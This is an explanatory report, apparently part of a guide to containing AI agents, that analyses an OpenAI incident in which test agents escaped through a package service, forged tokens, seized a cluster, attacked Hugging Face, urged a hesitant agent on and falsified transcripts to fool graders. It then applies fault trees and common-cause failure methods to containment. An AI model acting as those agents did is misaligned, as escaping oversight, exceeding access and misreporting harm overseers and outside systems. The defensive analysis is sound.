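The monitoring tool had raised an alert at 12:03 UTC. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, after the agents had taken control of the cluster. This time, OpenAI blocked the research containers' access to Artifactory and later removed the service from that environment.

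OpenAI says the attack on its own systems played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the evidence about the May, June and 19 July events comes from OpenAI itself, though CrowdStrike helped check its key findings. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and focused on 7 to 13 July. They didn't see OpenAI's report before it was published. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted any important removal.

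### What happened to each layer

Artifactory's weaknesses affected the identity, permission, network and admission layers, and the wider access that agents gained on 19 July made matters worse in all four. The table also covers detection, where the early failures were in how staff responded:

| Layer | Through Artifactory, from May to 13 July | Through wider access, on 19 July |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Agents shared a credential, created accounts and forged tokens | Agents obtained tokens for OpenAI's cloud identity and secrets services |
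| Permission | Agents wrote messages, then gained administrator rights over the service | Agents gained administrator rights over a cluster |
| Network | Artifactory contacted the internet for agents | Agents created load balancers open to the internet |
| Admission | Artifactory stored an agent's image under a trusted name | Agents started a privileged pod |
| Detection | Staff saw warning signs but let the tests continue | Agents read credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors |

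The identity layer failed much as Microsoft's did when Storm-0558 stole a signing key. Cancelling the agents' accounts would not have helped while the key still worked. During the clean-up, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

The network layer failed for both outbound and inbound traffic. Artifactory let agents send requests out. Agents also used stolen cloud credentials to create several internet-facing load balancers, which accept incoming traffic and spread it across multiple machines. OpenAI says these may have exposed a small part of its internal systems. Blocking outbound connections doesn't prevent this kind of exposure. That takes a separate rule about who may create internet-facing load balancers, and the agents had credentials that allowed them to.

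The admission layer nearly failed in a way that would have been hard to spot. From 9 July, agents used a flaw in Artifactory to store their own container image under the name of a trusted test image. They wanted a target machine in their test to run it, which would have given them control of the target and let them complete the task. If OpenAI's systems had then created or restarted such a target, they could have automatically fetched and run the agents' image. OpenAI found no evidence that another run fetched or ran the image. Wijk and colleagues also saw agents try to get Artifactory to deliver altered targets, but never saw them succeed.

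The image check in the running example identifies images by name, so it would have approved the substituted image. Checking a cryptographic fingerprint of the image's contents would have caught the substitution, provided the approved fingerprint came from somewhere other than Artifactory.

Detection is harder to judge, because the tools worked better than the response. OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitors with what it learned from the incident. An earlier alert also might not have been enough. Staff had one on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, and let the run continue. They dealt with each warning separately, as Eastern's managers did with the missing seals. OpenAI now expects staff to pause a run if they can't show within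 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

### The controls that held

On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect directly to the internet from there, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection. The agent then went through Artifactory instead. The network controls still worked after the sandbox had failed, which is good evidence that the two were independent.

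Some narrower barriers also held. After the rebuild, agents obtained tokens from Artifactory without logging in, but couldn't turn them into administrator tokens by the methods they tried that day. At Hugging Face, one agent stole a server's credentials and tried to read the cluster's secrets but couldn't, because the credentials covered only that server and its pod. Another agent proposed a change to Hugging Face's private code, but the change never reached the live system.

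The agents also broke into an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open to anyone on the internet. They gained full control of that customer's container and used it to relay traffic. Modal says the agents did not compromise its platform or the isolation between customers.

It is less clear whether the records stayed reliable. Agents tried to falsify their transcripts to fool the scoring program. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified parts in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The two findings may refer to different records. The falsifications were minor and apparently not meant to fool people, but they are a concern because monitors and investigators both depend on such records.

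### Single point of failure, common cause or cascade?

Artifactory was a single point of failure for internet access. OpenAI (2026) called the test environment "highly isolated" in its first disclosure, and this was true of direct connections. But an agent could reach the internet by defeating either the network block or Artifactory alone.

Suppose that the network block fails with probability d and Artifactory with probability s, independently of each other. If an agent had to defeat both, it would get out with probability ds. Because either one will do, the probability is

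P = 1 − (1 − d)(1 − s) ≈ d + s.

If d is 1 in 10,000 and s is 1 in 10, multiplying them gives 1 in 100,000, but the correct answer is about 1 in 10. Making the network block ten times better would barely change that answer. OpenAI seems to have put its effort into the stronger part. The Stack reports that while OpenAI's engineers were strengthening the sandbox, too little attention went to the "vulnerable bridge" across its perimeter.

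The incident was also a common-cause failure across the layers. Identity, permissions, network access and the supply of images all depended on Artifactory, a link that reliability engineers would call the "same connected system" coupling factor. But agents exploited at least four different flaws in Artifactory over several weeks, and the layers failed in different ways rather than all at once from a single fault. An analyst who counted only simultaneous failures, as is done in the standard nuclear data, might have recorded several unrelated events and estimated a low β.

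The events of 19 July were mainly a cascade. The agents used their control of Artifactory to reach the machine it ran on, then the cluster and the cloud account. Fixing one weakness in this sequence could have helped a great deal. If OpenAI had updated the Linux kernel, the agents would have needed another way onto that machine.

Comparing the possible repairs makes it fairly clear that the shared dependency on Artifactory mattered more than any one of the flaws. Updating the kernel would not have protected Hugging Face. Giving each run its own credential would have made the agents easier to trace and might have prevented the June takeover, but the message board of 8 July needed no credential. Cutting Artifactory off from the internet would have closed the agents' main way out, but they could still have used it to talk to each other. Only removing the agents' access to Artifactory would have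 prevented both uses.

### Why the July repair failed

OpenAI's repairs on 5 and 6 July dealt with the flaws it knew about. The rebuilt service ran the same software, accepted requests from the same kind of agents and could still contact the internet, so any other flaw that made it forward a request would give agents the same route to the internet.

Such a repair may achieve little. Suppose the software has five undiscovered flaws that could let agents out, and agents have an even chance of finding each one in a month. Their chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. Repairing one flaw reduces this only to 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. These numbers are invented, but the same will be true of any complex program under attack by many capable agents. Repairs are still worth making because each one removes a known way out, but they are a poor reason to resume a dangerous test.

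The message board made each remaining flaw more serious. Suppose that 1,200 agents each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out. If they can't communicate, 1.2 of them will escape on average. If they share what they find, there is still a 70% chance that at least one finds a way out, but then all 1,200 can use it, so the expected number of escapes rises to about 840. OpenAI had isolated the agents from each other as well as from the internet, and Artifactory undid both.

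Rebuilding Artifactory deleted the old messages but didn't change what the model had learned. During the weeks when agents could use the message board and reach the internet through Artifactory, OpenAI had been training the research model behind most of the attack. In some training tasks, agents earned rewards after probing systems they weren't supposed to touch, and this kind of behaviour became more common as one training run went on. A containment failure in training may therefore have made the later one more likely, even though OpenAI had closed the original route.

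### OpenAI's conclusion

OpenAI concludes that every security goal needs "multiple, overlapping, and independent security controls" to prevent, detect and limit attacks. It also recommends assuming that agents will find unknown flaws and attack the controls themselves. It has since redesigned its research environment along these lines.

This is the right lesson, but OpenAI overstates part of it by arguing that independent controls force a group of agents to get past all of them "simultaneously". The agents in this incident didn't have to, because they kept what they gained, including accounts, credentials and written instructions, and returned to it days later. The signing key stolen on 13 July was still useful on 19 July to agents running on another model. Independent controls make an intruder's job harder, but the intruder can defeat them one at a time unless somebody notices and undoes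 each breach.

It is also hard to tell from a list of controls whether they are independent. OpenAI's network block was separate from its sandbox, and a reviewer could reasonably have counted them as two layers. The weakness was in a service that OpenAI had provided partly to make the environment safer. OpenAI notes that gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes, or from a change to a system that doesn't appear to matter for security.

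### Can a sandbox be enough?

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, calls OpenAI's July repair a "band-aid" and criticises the company for rebuilding the service without fixing a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks.

In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes, Green also argues that harmful instructions could spread between agents much as a computer worm spreads by copying itself from one machine to the next. For this to happen, a message has to hijack an agent, and the agent has to pass the message on. OpenAI's agents were in separate sandboxes, but they left each other instructions in a shared package store, and those instructions changed what the recipients did. Green points out that personal AI assistants already have similar shared channels in email, Slack and shared documents.

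OpenAI's records support the claim that messages changed the agents' behaviour. One agent recognised that it should not harm real systems without authorisation, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as permission and continued. But some agents refused to join the attack, and a few tried to stop it. Green acknowledges that nobody has yet seen a self-spreading message of this kind outside research.

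His argument is stronger for personal assistants than for test agents. An assistant that couldn't read email or shared documents would be of little use, so its owner can't simply close those channels. OpenAI's test agents had no need to exchange messages, and a read-only store could probably have supplied most of what they got from Artifactory.

Some security experts think the sandbox was not very good. Shortly after the first disclosure, Thomas Ptacek argued that an openly available model from 2025, with the right tools, could escape in this way and attack most networks. According to Willison, Ptacek thought the incident was surprising only to people who had assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were sounder. The shared credential, the old kernel and the response to the 27 June alert support this view. However, OpenAI later reported that the agents had found several flaws unknown to the software's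 maker, which makes it less likely that a much weaker model would have managed the whole attack.

Improvements in sandboxing may not keep up with more capable models. Schneier's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) quotes the security company Trail of Bits, which tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber and concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain a modern agent skilled at hacking. Even a harmless-looking feature such as a display gave the agent more to attack. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

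The evidence from OpenAI shows that sandboxing can still help, since the direct network block held even against an agent that controlled the virtual machine. The evidence also shows that a sandbox is only as strong as the services it lets an agent use, and even very basic services can be a problem. Green reports that in September, OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model after catching an agent using name lookups to reach an outside chatbot. Name lookups are one of the two exceptions in the running example's egress policy.

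## How can a team find the shared causes in its own containment?

A team can look for shared causes by asking what each containment layer depends on. Nuclear analysts start instead by grouping a plant's similar components that could fail together, which the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls a key step in modelling common-cause failures. Containment layers are too different from one another to group this way.

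### Listing the dependencies

The team lists its layers and writes down seven things for each: where its configuration comes from, who administers it, which credentials can change it, what software enforces it, which machine runs that software, who supplies it and what monitors it. Then the team marks every entry that appears under more than one layer. For the coding agent in the running example, the result might look like this:

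| Dependency | Identity | Permission | Network | Admission | Shared by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration source | Main repository | Main repository | Main repository | Main repository | All four |
| Administrators | Platform team | Platform team | Platform team | Platform team | All four |
| Credential that can change it | Deployment account | Deployment account | Deployment account | Deployment account | All four |
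| Software | API server | API server, cloud access service | Network plugin, proxy | API server, image-checking service | Three |
| Host | API server's machine | API server's machine, cloud | Agent's machine, proxy's machine | API server's machine, image checker's machine | Three |
| Supplier | Kubernetes | Kubernetes, cloud provider | Plugin and proxy developers | Kubernetes, image checker's developer | Three |
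| Monitoring | Cluster audit log | Cluster audit log | Proxy log | Cluster audit log | Three |

The network layer has its own software, but the same people and the same account control it.

The next step is to ask what each shared entry depends on. The deployment account's token might be readable from the engineers' laptops, and all the engineers might log in through one identity provider. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) describes a similar dependency in the oil and gas industry. During a fire, several emergency valves closed too slowly. At first this looked like a fault common to the valves, but all of them got their power from one hydraulic unit, which a list of valves would not have included. Workers had recently overhauled the unit and had probably left air in the lines.

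Two more rows would cover failures from 2026 that the seven standard rows could miss. One is for services the agent is allowed to use, since OpenAI's package service undid several containment layers without being one itself. The other is for anything the layers' designers assumed without checking, such as that Irregular's test machines had no internet access. Labels are also worth listing alongside the configuration source, because two admission rules may rely on the same label.

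Past mistakes are another source of entries, even if they did no harm. For each failure caused by a mistake in design, installation or maintenance, Hauge and colleagues asked whether it could have affected several components within a short time. If so, they recorded a "potential" common-cause failure. They left these out of their main frequency estimates but used them to find weaknesses. A team could review its own records in the same way. For example, an engineer who once pasted a test rule into the live egress policy could probably have pasted one into the admission rules as well.

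### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

The table shows what the layers share but not which shared part matters most. A fault tree can help the team work that out. It starts with the failure the team wants to prevent, here a dangerous action that gets past every layer, and works back to its causes. The four layers meet at an AND gate, which means that everything below it has to happen, because the action has to get past all of them. Each layer has an OR gate for its possible causes of failure, which means that any one of them is enough.

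Suppose that I, P, N and A stand for the identity, permission, network and admission layers failing separately. C is a bad configuration change that opens every layer except identity, because it loosens the rules but can't make the API server accept a forged token. S is the theft of an administrator account, here the deployment account, that can change all four. The tree then reads:

(I or S) and (P or C or S) and (N or C or S) and (A or C or S).

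A cut set is any set of events that makes this expression true. It is minimal if leaving out any one event would keep at least one layer working. S is in every bracket, so the theft is a minimal cut set by itself. C is in three brackets and I is in the fourth, so together they form a cut set. The theft together with a network failure is also a cut set, but not a minimal one, because the theft alone is enough.

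To compare the minimal cut sets, the team needs the probability that each event is in effect when the agent tries something dangerous. This example uses invented values of 0.01 for each separate failure, 0.001 for the bad change and 0.0005 for the theft.

| Minimal cut set | Calculation | Probability | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen account | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 98% |
| Bad change and identity failure | 0.001 × 0.01 | 0.00001 | 2% |
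| Four separate failures | 0.01⁴ | 0.00000001 | 0.002% |

The total is about 0.00051, or 1 in 2,000. Adding the rows slightly overstates it because two of the events could occur at once, but they are so rare that the difference is negligible. Multiplying the four layers' separate failure rates would have given only the last row, which is about 51,000 times too low.

The bad change is twice as likely as the theft, so a team might reasonably want to deal with it first. The tree shows that this would achieve very little:

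| Improvement | Joint failure probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00051 |
| Prevent every bad configuration change | 0.00050 |
| Make each layer ten times as reliable | 0.00050 |
| Limit the account to two layers | 0.00001 |

Limiting the account helps because a thief would then need another failure in the other two layers. After that, the bad change accounts for nearly all the remaining risk, so it becomes worth preventing.

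The last row leaves out the risk from administering the other two layers. If they have their own account, with the same chance of theft, the total stays near 0.00001 as long as the thefts are independent. But if a thief who has one account also gets the other 1 time in 10, perhaps because one engineer uses both, that adds 0.0005 × 0.1 = 0.00005 and brings the total to about 0.00006. Sharing an engineer would then be the largest cause of joint failure and should have its own event in the tree.

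### The checklist in IEC 61508

The tree covers only the shared causes that somebody has listed. Reliability engineers account for the rest with the beta factor, the fraction of a safeguard's failures that come from causes it shares with the others. Without failure records, many estimate it with a checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems such as emergency shutdown controls.

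IEC (1997) sets out the checklist in a draft of the standard's sixth part. The engineer answers questions about a system's redundant channels, adds up the points for each "yes" and looks up β in a table. For the electronics that make the decisions, a score below 45 gives a β of 5%, and a score of 120 or more gives 0.5%. For sensors and valves, the values run from 10% down to 1%. A few of the questions have natural counterparts in containment:

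| Question about the electronics | Points | Counterpart in containment |
|---|---|---|
| Has the system passed tests for heat, vibration, interference and so on? | 20 | Has the stack withstood realistic attacks? |
| Do the channels use different electrical technologies? | 7 | Do the layers enforce their rules in different ways? |
| Do maintainers have training in common-cause failures? | 5 | Do administrators know which parts the layers share? |
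| Are the channels on separate circuit boards? | 4 | Do the layers run on separate machines? |
| Do different people maintain each channel, at different times? | 2.5 | Do different people change each layer, at different times? |
| Did the channels' designers work without communicating? | 2 | Did separate teams write the rules? |

The checklist also gives credit for noticing a shared failure before it has spread. If a cooling fan breaks, the channels it serves overheat at different speeds, and the second may fail tens of minutes after the first. An automatic test that catches the first failure can shut the equipment down safely in the meantime. The method therefore splits the points into X, for measures that work better with such tests, and Y, for the others. The score becomes

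X(Z + 1) + Y,

where Z runs from 0 to 2 depending on how many faults the tests catch and how often they run. In one of the draft's examples, X is 33.5 and Y is 25.5. Without useful tests the score is 59, which gives a β of 2%. With the best tests it is 33.5 × 3 + 25.5 = 126, which gives 0.5%.

For the electronics, Z is zero unless the diagnostic tests run at least every five minutes. The system must also respond to a detected fault in time, normally by shutting down. This is a good rule for agents, which often defeat layers one at a time. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert more than five hours before staff began stopping the tests, so that monitoring would earn no credit under the checklist.

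The questions are useful for containment, but the numbers aren't, because the method applies only to hardware. IEC considered it impracticable to model "systematic" failures, such as software faults, and warned against using the result as an overall failure rate. IEC (2010) still describes the method as covering hardware-related failures. Most shared causes in containment are software flaws, wrong settings and stolen credentials, which the method leaves out. Even a system that scores zero gets a β of only 5%, partly because the standard's other requirements are meant to keep systematic failures rare. A company that hasn't followed those requirements can't assume its systematic failures are rare.

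The scoring would also favour the wrong things. Passing the environmental tests earns ten times as many points as having designers who worked separately, which may be sensible for a controller next to a furnace but not for a firewall rule. According to the draft, its tables rest on engineering judgement because no suitable data existed. The cut-offs are also abrupt. β should drop from 5% at a score of 44.5 to 2% at 45, but one of the draft's examples lists both values for 44.5.

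Later work gives more reason for caution. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat (2024), in *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*, counted 37 questions in the 2010 edition and found no explanation of how it assigns the points, which makes it hard to add new questions. They propose 33 more, mostly about people and programmable controllers. Some suit containment well, such as whether each channel runs separately developed software. Their proposed formula caps β at 10%, 20% or 30% depending on whether the company's safety culture is strong, moderate or poor, so a single judgement about culture can triple the cap.

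Hauge and colleagues checked values of β against about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations. They suggest 11% to 20% for seven groups of valves, detectors and other instruments, compared with 5% to 7% in the industry's 2013 handbook. All seven values are higher than any in the 1997 table. If engineers underestimated shared failures in equipment they had tested regularly for years, a security team's first guess is unlikely to be more accurate.

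### Breaking one shared part on purpose

A dependency table records what the team believes, so it needs testing. Software companies have an established method for this, called fault injection or chaos engineering. In 2011, Netflix described a tool called Chaos Monkey that randomly shut down the company's servers to check that customers could still watch films. A containment team would check that the system still refuses forbidden actions when components fail.

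Aaron Rinehart's team at the US health company UnitedHealth Group applied the idea to security around 2017. The team opened network ports without authorisation, expecting the firewalls to detect and block the change every time. By Rinehart's account, they did so only about 60% of the time, because settings had drifted apart between environments. A separate configuration tool that the team had not counted on caught the change every time.

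A team can run this kind of test on a copy of its agent's environment that has no real data and no live credentials. A script inside the agent's pod attempts a fixed list of forbidden actions. The team then disables or corrupts one shared part, runs the script again and compares the results. The script should make the attempts directly instead of asking the agent to, because a refusal by the model would look like a working containment layer. The script also needs permission to start pods. Otherwise the permission layer will refuse those requests before they reach the admission layer, and the admission layer will go untested.

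For the running example, the earlier analysis predicts these results:

| Change to the copy | Connect to an unlisted address | Start an unapproved image | Start a privileged pod |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Crash the image-checking service, set to fail open | Refused | Allowed | Refused |
| Give the namespace the trusted tools' labels | Refused from an ordinary pod | Allowed | Allowed |
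| Delete the egress and admission rules in the repository | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Stop the API server | Probably refused | Refused | Refused |

A row in which one change allows several actions indicates a shared cause. The last row shows that sharing isn't always dangerous. Three layers depend on the API server, but if it stops, nobody can start a new pod. An API server that kept running but returned wrong results, as Cloudflare's old traffic engine did, could be much worse. The team should therefore test shared parts by corrupting them as well as by switching them off.

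The team should judge each test by what happened. For a network test, it should check whether a server outside the cluster received the connection, because Kubernetes will display an egress policy even if no plugin enforces it. Where two controls should block the same action, such as the egress policy and the proxy, the team has to test with each disabled in turn, because one working control can block the action even when the other is broken.

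Microsoft uses five review questions for its own agent platform, and several of them suggest further tests. One is whether the agent can inspect, change or bypass the machinery that supplies its tools, identity, policy or credentials. Another is whether it can get around a control by reaching the same result through a different tool or route. Microsoft had blocked an action in one tool, but the action still worked through another channel. The agent that shut down a virtual machine without finishing its safety checks had also used a route that the approval policy didn't cover. The test script should therefore try to get each forbidden result in every way the team can think of.

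A third question is whether an operation reliably stops being autonomous when evidence is missing, out of date or ambiguous. A team can test this by turning off the logging service halfway through a task. The other two questions are how sensitive data could enter or leave the agent's environment, and whether the platform can trace each important action to the person who asked for it, the authority it used and the evidence behind it. Microsoft's statement that a "no" to any of the five meant its agent wasn't properly guarded can't be literally true, because "no" is the safe answer to the questions about bypassing controls.

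These tests need far fewer attempts than the hundreds of millions it would take to demonstrate a tiny joint miss rate. If a webhook ignores a namespace with a certain label, it will do so every time, so one attempt is enough. The tests show what happens once a shared part has failed, but not how often it will fail. They can also miss shared parts that exist only in the live system, such as an administrator's token left on a production machine.

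### Why rankings are more reliable than probabilities

The nuclear industry has recorded common-cause failures for decades, and countries pool the records in a database. The security field has nothing comparable for containment layers, and published reports of breaches and outages rarely give enough information to calculate a failure rate.

Even good records leave a lot of uncertainty. Hauge and colleagues studied equipment groups with about 14,000 components. These components had 795 dangerous failures that automatic checks didn't detect, of which 211 belonged to common-cause events. Some installations had no common-cause events for certain types of equipment, while others had many. A company with one set of layers around its agents may run them for years before it has its first common-cause event.

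A team can run the same dangerous actions through every layer and count the ones that all of them miss, as Yang did to work out how many independent layers a stack is equivalent to. If a stack catches all of 560 such actions, the team can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1 in 190, a limit ten times the total miss rate in the worked example. Testing more actions would lower that limit, but only for the configuration tested. To learn how often bad changes occur, the team has to watch the live system over time. If each bad change lasts about a day, a year without one shows only that days with a bad change are probably rarer than 1 in 120, and the example assumed 1 in 1,000.

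The order of the risks can still be fairly clear. If every probability in the worked example could be three times too high or too low, the total could be anywhere from about 0.00017 to 0.0016, which is too wide a range to promise a particular level of safety. But the stolen account would still be the largest contributor, because its cut set is 50 times as likely as the one with the bad change, and errors of this size could reduce that ratio by a factor of 27 at most. A team that distrusts its estimates can repeat the calculation with high and low values and act first on whichever risk stays largest.

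A ranking can include only the causes the team has thought of. Even a careful fault tree of OpenAI's test environment would not have shown the agents' escape route if it had left out the package service.

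## Which changes make layers more independent, and what do they cost?

In the worked example, theft of the deployment account made up 98% of the risk, so dividing that account's powers is the obvious place to start.

### Separate authority

The company could give each layer an owner whose account can change only that layer. The platform team would keep the agent's identity and roles, a network team would manage the egress rules, and a security team would decide which programs may run. This would remove the shared administrators and the shared credential.

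The division is easy to undo by accident, because an account that can grant permissions may be able to give itself back the rights it lost. The platform team's account must therefore not be able to grant rights over the other layers. A full cluster administrator can still override everyone, so at least one layer should be outside the cluster, such as a firewall in the cloud provider's network under a separate account.

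OpenAI is applying part of this idea by preventing agents and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries or opening new outbound paths. Microsoft divides authority among the people who share its Azure SRE Agent. An operator can manage the agent's shared tools and settings, but only an administrator can approve high-privilege actions. Neither company gives figures on what its limits have stopped.

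Separate approval slows legitimate work for the same reason it slows an intruder. Suppose the coding agent needs a new service, which requires an egress exception, a cloud permission and an approved image, each from a different team. If each team answers within a day 80% of the time, independently of the others, all three do so only 0.8³ = 51% of the time. Engineers will also want an emergency account that, like the old deployment account, can change every layer during an outage. Keeping this account offline and requiring two people to use it makes it less dangerous but slower to use in an emergency.

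Making layers more independent can take considerable staff time. From April 2026, Anthropic cut standing access to model weights and customer data, blocked outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default and retired shared internal services. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work. Anthropic admits that this work did not cover evaluations, especially those run by outside companies, where its models had reached the internet.

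### Separate enforcement

Dividing authority achieves little if the agent can reach the programs that enforce the division. Microsoft's credential broker, the proxy that keeps real credentials out of the sandbox, addresses one such weakness.

Suppose an agent uses the program git to submit a patch. Git asks for a credential in the usual way, but receives a meaningless string called a handle. The request then goes to the proxy, which makes four checks:

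- The handle belongs to the tool call now in progress.
- The request is going to the approved repository.
- The operation is the approved one, such as pushing a single branch.
- Nobody has used the handle before.

Only then does the proxy add a short-lived real credential. Git and the other tools work without modification.

If the sandbox holds no working credentials, an agent that takes it over doesn't also get past the identity layer. A list of approved destinations can't give this protection, because a thief would often use a stolen GitHub credential on GitHub, which the agent has to reach.

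Secrets can still enter the sandbox as ordinary data, for example when the agent reads a configuration file with a password in it. Microsoft is testing a filter to remove them before they reach the model. The broker also can't assess whether an authorised action is wise, so Microsoft still requires human approval for every change and blocks deletions. These restrictions greatly limit an agent meant to work alone. Microsoft is building a separate guard that would let low-risk actions through based on the operation, its target and the supporting evidence. Microsoft calls this the least settled part of its design.

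OpenAI now puts two network controls around high-risk agents, one at the sandbox and one in the cluster's infrastructure. An agent that takes over its sandbox still has to get past the cluster's control. But two controls that allow the same service share any weakness in it, as the package service showed in July. OpenAI is therefore also isolating, restricting or replacing the services its agents can reach. High-risk agents may use the internet only through a cached service.

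That exception needs careful watching. In May, agents in an unrelated research workload had controlled internet access through a service called WebCache. They used it to set up a relay on Hugging Face's site and send requests through the relay.

Anthropic at first ran all of its desktop agent, Cowork, inside a virtual machine, so no program outside it had the authority to make exceptions. In Claude Code, by contrast, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, and a persuasive prompt or a tired user can lead to a command running unsandboxed. Putting a control out of the agent's reach is therefore not enough if the agent can get exceptions by asking.

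The strict design made Cowork less reliable. If the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork didn't work at all, and Claude couldn't help find the fault. Anthropic moved the agent's main loop out of the virtual machine and left only code execution inside. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal, because the virtual machine still limits which files and network addresses that code can reach. It also moved local tool servers onto the user's own machine, partly because they were hard to audit inside the virtual machine and broke when it was updated. Administrators now have to decide which of these servers to trust.

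### Limiting the reach of one change

Google, Cloudflare and CrowdStrike suffered outages after a change reached every machine before anyone had seen what it did. A staged rollout applies a change to a small group first and continues only if that group stays healthy. With cells, the groups are permanent because a company runs several complete copies of its system, each with its own machines and configuration, and assigns each agent to one of them.

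For containment, the usual signs of health are not enough, because a missing egress policy causes no errors. The company would have to run its script of forbidden actions in the first cell before continuing. Suppose it has 20 cells, and a bad change would otherwise stay in all of them for a week, or 3,360 cell-hours. If the script catches a bad change after one hour in one cell, the exposure is a single cell-hour. If it misses 10% of bad changes, the average is

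0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3,360 ≈ 337 cell-hours.

This is a tenfold improvement. Nearly all of the remaining exposure comes from changes the script misses, so a better script would reduce it much more than a smaller first stage would.

Cells limit how many agents a bad change leaves uncontained, but all four layers still fail together within an affected cell. The company can reduce that risk by releasing changes one layer at a time and running the script between releases. If a commit deleted both the egress policies and the admission rules, the script would detect the open network before the admission rules disappeared. This wouldn't work for the earlier label change, because a two-line edit to one namespace loosened two admission rules at once.

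Staging also delays urgent repairs. A reasonable compromise is to stage any change that might widen access and send changes that only narrow it to all cells at once. But misclassifying a change could have serious consequences, and engineers have to keep track of cells with different rules during each rollout.

Failing closed prevents a crash in one component from opening every control that depends on it, at the cost of more downtime. If each of four layers is unavailable 0.1% of the time, and losing any one of them stops the agent, the agent is down

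1 − 0.999⁴ ≈ 0.4% of the time,

or about 35 hours a year instead of 9. Stopping can do damage too, for example if the agent is halfway through changing a database. Unreliable layers also give managers a reason to switch back to failing open.

### What nuclear regulators require of different mechanisms

Digital protection systems in reactors have a similar problem, because redundant channels may run copies of the same software. *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) is non-binding guidance for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff who review such systems. The NRC considers that traditional design analysis can't predict how likely a shared software fault is, so applicants have to assume one occurs and work out what would happen to the plant.

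An applicant then has to show that it can prevent the failure or limit its effects, or that the failure adds no significant risk. Otherwise, the plant needs a different means of protection and a documented reason why the same fault is unlikely to disable it. The control room normally also needs displays and manual controls that don't depend on the digital system.

The NRC warns that "diversity needs to be paired with independence". Reviewers accept different mechanisms as enough only if each can do the job alone and they share no power supply, memory or communications link whose failure could defeat them all. The mechanisms also can't share engineering or maintenance tools whose failure could affect all of them. The running example would fail this test however different its four layers were, because one deployment program maintains every rule.

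Reviewers assess a minor system that connects to an important one with the same methods they use for the important one. Under this principle, OpenAI would have examined its package service as closely as its network block.

Applicants can rely on testing instead of diversity only if the tests cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs, which is realistic only for very simple devices. A containment team could use a few of these. For instance, the NRC accepts a one-way hardware link as a way to keep intruders out of safety systems. A company could use a similar link to send approved packages into a test environment, and agents couldn't send anything out through it. Someone would have to decide in advance which packages the agents might need.

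Requirements like these can delay improvements. Thomas and Scarola (2018), in *Strategy for Implementation of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems*, called the qualification of digital controls a major impediment to replacing ageing analog equipment in US reactors, and singled out common-cause failure as a difficult issue. In 2023 the NRC agreed to let applicants use risk-based arguments, which can let a plant omit a second, different automatic system. The guidance is still developing, and the NRC's *Protecting Against Hazards from Common Causes in Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2026) is a draft.

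The NRC's guide covers hidden design faults but not stolen credentials. Its advice on diversity is still consistent with the finding that text rules and a language-model judge overlap much less than two such judges do. Ghanem similarly prefers rule-based tools and mathematical proofs to a second model wherever they cover the relevant property. These tools and proofs don't share a model's blind spots, but they miss anything nobody thought to specify.

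### Can more protection make a system less safe?

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts called for more guards at US nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could make the sites less secure. New guards can introduce a shared cause of failure, for example if one is working with the attackers. Guards may put in less effort because they rely on each other, which Sagan calls social shirking. Managers may also take more risks because they feel safer. In a passage quoted by Farnam Street, Sagan also cautioned that "independence in theory (or in design) is not necessarily independence in fact."

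All three effects have parallels in containment. The Trivy scanner and the ingress-nginx webhook were safeguards that gave intruders access to credentials. Eastern's mechanics assumed that somebody else fitted the seals. And Anthropic says that a tight perimeter lets a company relax its oversight, which is why it offers a container in which Claude Code can run without asking for approval. This may be a good trade, but if a new layer cuts the joint miss rate tenfold and the company then exposes itself to ten times as many dangerous actions, as many will get through as before.

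Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan's conclusion depends on how strong these effects are. One of Sagan's illustrations starts with a guard who is 75% effective. Each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. If each guard's effectiveness is e and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of n guards stops an attack is

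1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

Bunn kept the starting point but made each new guard reduce the others' effectiveness by a proportion of its current value:

| Guards | Lose 15 points each time | Lose 15% each time | Lose 5% each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Six guards are useless under Sagan's assumption but stop almost every attack under Bunn's mildest one. Bunn noted that no public data showed which assumption was right, and recommended finding out through exercises with mock attackers. He also noted that a larger guard force can require two people for critical tasks, while a small one may not have enough staff. Similarly, a small company may not have enough staff to give each containment layer a different owner.

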